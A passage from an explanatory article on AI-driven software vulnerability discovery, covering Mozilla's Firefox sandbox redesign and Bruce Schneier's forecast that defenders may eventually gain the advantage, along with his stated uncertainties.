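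Mozilla has good evidence that a similar approach works. Outside researchers had several times used one feature of Firefox's design to escape its *sandbox*, the barrier that confines each website's code. Mozilla changed the design instead of fixing each case. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw many failed attempts to escape by the same route. Changes like this don't appear in a count of fixed bugs, though they may do as much for security as hundreds of fixes.

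### Schneier's case for the long run

Schneier accepts most of these difficulties and still expects defenders to end up with the advantage. He argues that once a defender fixes a flaw, attackers can never use it again in an updated program. He expects AI to let developers run the same search before each release, so new software should ship without flaws that are easy to find. He calls perfect code impossible, but thinks that if the technology becomes good enough, code could be "essentially vulnerability-free".

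He also argues that once the easy flaws are gone, finding the rest will take a lot of computing power. Defenders can pool their results, so that one discovery protects everybody who uses the affected software. Attackers can also spread their computing costs, since a flaw in a popular component works against many targets. Each remaining flaw also becomes more valuable to them. He expects some attackers to behave like intelligence agencies, saving flaws that they think nobody else knows about and using them rarely.

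His forecast depends on several things he says he doesn't know. Models might not learn to write secure code reliably, and attackers might learn to manipulate the defenders' own AI systems. He is less confident that AI can fix flaws than that it can find them, because a good patch requires thorough testing and a wider understanding of the program. In his May essay, he wrote that finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them, and he predicted a more dangerous period before defenders gained the advantage.

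Firefox supports part of Schneier's forecast. Mozilla's developers kept up with more than 400 fixes in a month, although this took contributions from over 100 people and many long days. The ledger shows what happens to projects without such a team, and Schneier's forecast depends on AI doing most of the fixing for them. He also thinks software licences would have to change, because only the vendor can currently decide when to patch a commercial product.

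For devices that nobody can patch, he suggests AI systems that inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the flaw. The flaw would remain, and the protection would last only while somebody kept the filter running and attackers found no way past it.
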